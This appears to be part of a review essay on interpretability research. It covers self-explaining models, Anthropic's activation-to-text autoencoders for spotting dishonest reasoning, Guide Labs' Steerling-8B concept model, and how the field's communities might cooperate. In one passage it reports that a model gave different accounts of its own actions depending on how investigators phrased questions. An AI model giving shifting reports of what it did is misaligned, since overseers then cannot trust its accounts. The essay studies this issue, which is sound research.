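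Singh and colleagues recognise that the explaining model can invent things. They suggest grounding its statements in documents and splitting the work into many small steps that people can check separately. Researchers can also give the model a function with a known rule and test whether it recovers the rule. Another test is whether an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do next. If a language model does the grading, researchers have to check whether it rates its own output too highly.

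Later research has given the explaining model more than text as input. Anthropic describes techniques such as its natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, as a way to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the translating model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. This is a good reason to check the sentences with other methods, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Opus 4.6.

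Interactive explanations have a less promising record when people rely on them directly. In several of the user experiments, fluent explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Claude Mythos 5 also gave different accounts of its actions depending on how investigators phrased the question. Singh and colleagues themselves cite an analysis of many studies in which the benefit of explanations ranged from none to large. A patient who asks the chatbot why ibuprofen is safe may get a more persuasive argument for taking it. The approach is therefore much better suited to investigators who can test a suggestion than to patients who can't.

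### Models that are understandable by design

All these proposals take the model as given, but the company Guide Labs changes how the model is built. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to use named concepts as it learns to predict text.

To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, then reduced them to about 33,000 concepts. It trained another model to label text with these concepts, and that model labelled more than a trillion tokens. Steerling then learned to predict the labels along with the text.

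Most of Steerling is a transformer. Just before the output, however, the model has to express its activations as a sum of concepts plus a remainder that no named concept covers. In simplified form, the raw score of a possible token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\, v_k^\top W_y + u^\top W_y,$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $v_k$ is the direction that represents it, $u$ is the remainder, and $W_y$ contains the output weights for the token. Because this is a plain sum, each concept's share of the score is exact.

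Suppose "ibuprofen" gets a score of 5.0, made up of 2.0 from "back pain", 1.5 from "over-the-counter medicine", −0.5 from "kidney disease" and 2.0 from the remainder. A developer can see that "kidney disease" lowered the score only slightly. Without retraining the model, she can triple that concept's contribution, which reduces the score to 4.0 and makes ibuprofen about 2.7 times less likely relative to any token whose score hasn't changed.

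Steerling is also a diffusion model and can generate several tokens at once. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, so researchers can hide a word of the prompt without giving the model unfamiliar input. That should ease one of the main problems with deletion tests on ordinary models.

#### What it costs in capability

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's effect on performance by training ordinary next-token models and diffusion models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. They express it through scaling exponents, which describe how the best model size and amount of data grow with computing power, so it doesn't translate directly into a loss of benchmark points. The concept layer takes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, and they estimate it would take up less than 1% in the largest models.

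Steerling scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that it is competitive, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differed in training data and computing power. The comparison of models with and without the concept layer is better evidence.

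The more surprising claim is that larger models became easier to understand. They predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, separated them better from the remainder, and relied on them more to produce output. Guide Labs built the model and chose these measures, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

A harder problem is that the exact sum covers only the last step. The formula shows that "kidney disease" contributed −0.5, but the transformer that set the concept's strength is as hard to interpret as any other. The remainder could also contain the actual cause of the error. Madsen and colleagues can answer that the output does depend on the concepts, because changing a concept changes the text, and that the share of the prediction that bypasses the concepts shrinks with scale. This makes Steerling more transparent than a standard model with labels attached after training.

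It still doesn't meet Moshkovitz and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model, which requires decision logic that is explicit and simple enough for a person to follow. Their statement that nobody knows how to build such a large language model therefore still holds. Calderon and Reichart might be satisfied with less. Their goal is built-in interpretability with as little loss of performance as possible, and they call models that explain themselves a promising path to this "holy grail" of their field.

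Guide Labs' approach also cannot repair a chatbot that a company has already trained. A developer would have to adopt it before a costly training run and trust that results from an 8-billion-parameter model hold for models hundreds of times larger.

### Where the proposals compete

All the proposals would benefit from a collection of conversations in which the chatbot gave unsafe advice, along with some way to tell whether a change helped. They differ in what they would count as success and in what they need:

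| Approach | Main requirements | Success with the ibuprofen error |
|---|---|---|
| Define goals first | Researchers and developers to take part in tests | Developers find the cause more often with the explanation |
| Solve current safety problems | Access to the model and interpretability staff | Fewer unsafe answers in new conversations |
| Reverse-engineer the model | The same access and staff, for longer | An account that predicts errors with other drugs |
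| Explain the surrounding system | User researchers and a willing clinic | The patient or a pharmacist notices the error |
| Use models as explainers | Transcripts and computing time | A hypothesis that survives testing |
| Build understandable models | A new training run | Concepts that reveal the error and let developers correct it |

The proposals in the second and third rows compete most sharply because they need the same people. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. In a group that small, moving ten people from circuits to monitoring would noticeably affect both.

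User research competes less directly with circuit tracing for people, because someone who runs studies in clinics would probably not otherwise be tracing circuits. But the two compete for conference places and research grants. Training a model like Steerling mostly uses computing power and engineers, so it competes more with a company's other training runs than with its interpretability team.

The clinic should probably tell patients straight away what the chatbot can't see, and try a better instruction. It can then have a model search the transcripts for patterns, and test any it finds. Studying activations makes sense if errors persist or return after an update. A company that trains models for thousands of clinics has more reason to pay for such study, because it can spread the cost and because an unexplained error may reappear in all of them.

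### Getting the communities to work together

Most of these groups have some claim to be missing what another group knows. Mosbach and colleagues asked the people they surveyed what interpretability research lacked, and 25% of the answers mentioned a unified understanding or a big picture. In 10%, the complaint was that researchers don't agree on which methods are reliable. On this basis they make four recommendations:

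- **Think about the big picture:** look for facts that hold across models and combine existing findings, instead of reporting what one model does.
- **Do more actionable work:** show how a finding could make a system fairer, more efficient or more robust.
- **Put people at the centre:** use realistic tasks, run user studies and work with other disciplines.
- **Agree on methods:** build standard tests, preferably ones that establish causes and not only correlations.

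The four recommendations are meant for the field as a whole, since a single paper could hardly follow them all and stay focused. Several respondents did not accept the premise and valued the research for its own sake. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

Calderon and Reichart focus on reaching people outside NLP. They want authors to say in the introduction who a method is for and what need it meets, and to publish in other fields' venues. They also recommend software with clear guides and attractive charts. This seems to work, since researchers in other fields often chose SHAP and LIME for their convenient software. Their history also points to a risk that good software can spread a method to tasks it doesn't suit. Calderon and Reichart therefore want NLP researchers to find out whether written explanations, already popular in other fields, are faithful enough to replace older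 methods.

Researchers have made most progress on shared benchmarks. AxBench, which tests steering, and the benchmark for circuits and concepts let groups compare methods on the same tasks, and both gave disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite AxBench, a test designed for model internals, in arguing that explanations often give people too little control over a model. But both benchmarks cover short, well-defined tasks, and neither would show whether an explanation of the ibuprofen advice was any good.

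Joint work with user researchers has begun on a smaller scale. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan helped run the experiment in which links to sources improved people's judgement more than explanations did, and she is also an author of the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues. That paper suggests that such teams find out which automated scores predict that an explanation will help someone. If they find one, machine-learning researchers could keep their fast tests with more reason to trust them, but would still need to repeat the check for each kind of task.

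Methods also move between forums, companies and open models. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages gradients over many positions in a text, but some gradients are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor results. It also incorporates the R-lens, another improvement that first appeared on LessWrong. They released the code and a demonstration that runs on an open Qwen model.

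Outsiders can't tell from a shared tool whether a finding about Qwen is also true of Claude. Companies could test well-known findings from open models on their own models and publish the results, including the failures. For a circuit found in Llama, a company could report whether it found a counterpart, whether disabling it had the same effect, and how many prompts it tried. Such a report would reveal much less than the model's weights or architecture would. Embedded assessors could confirm the result, and university researchers would learn which of their findings are worth pursuing.
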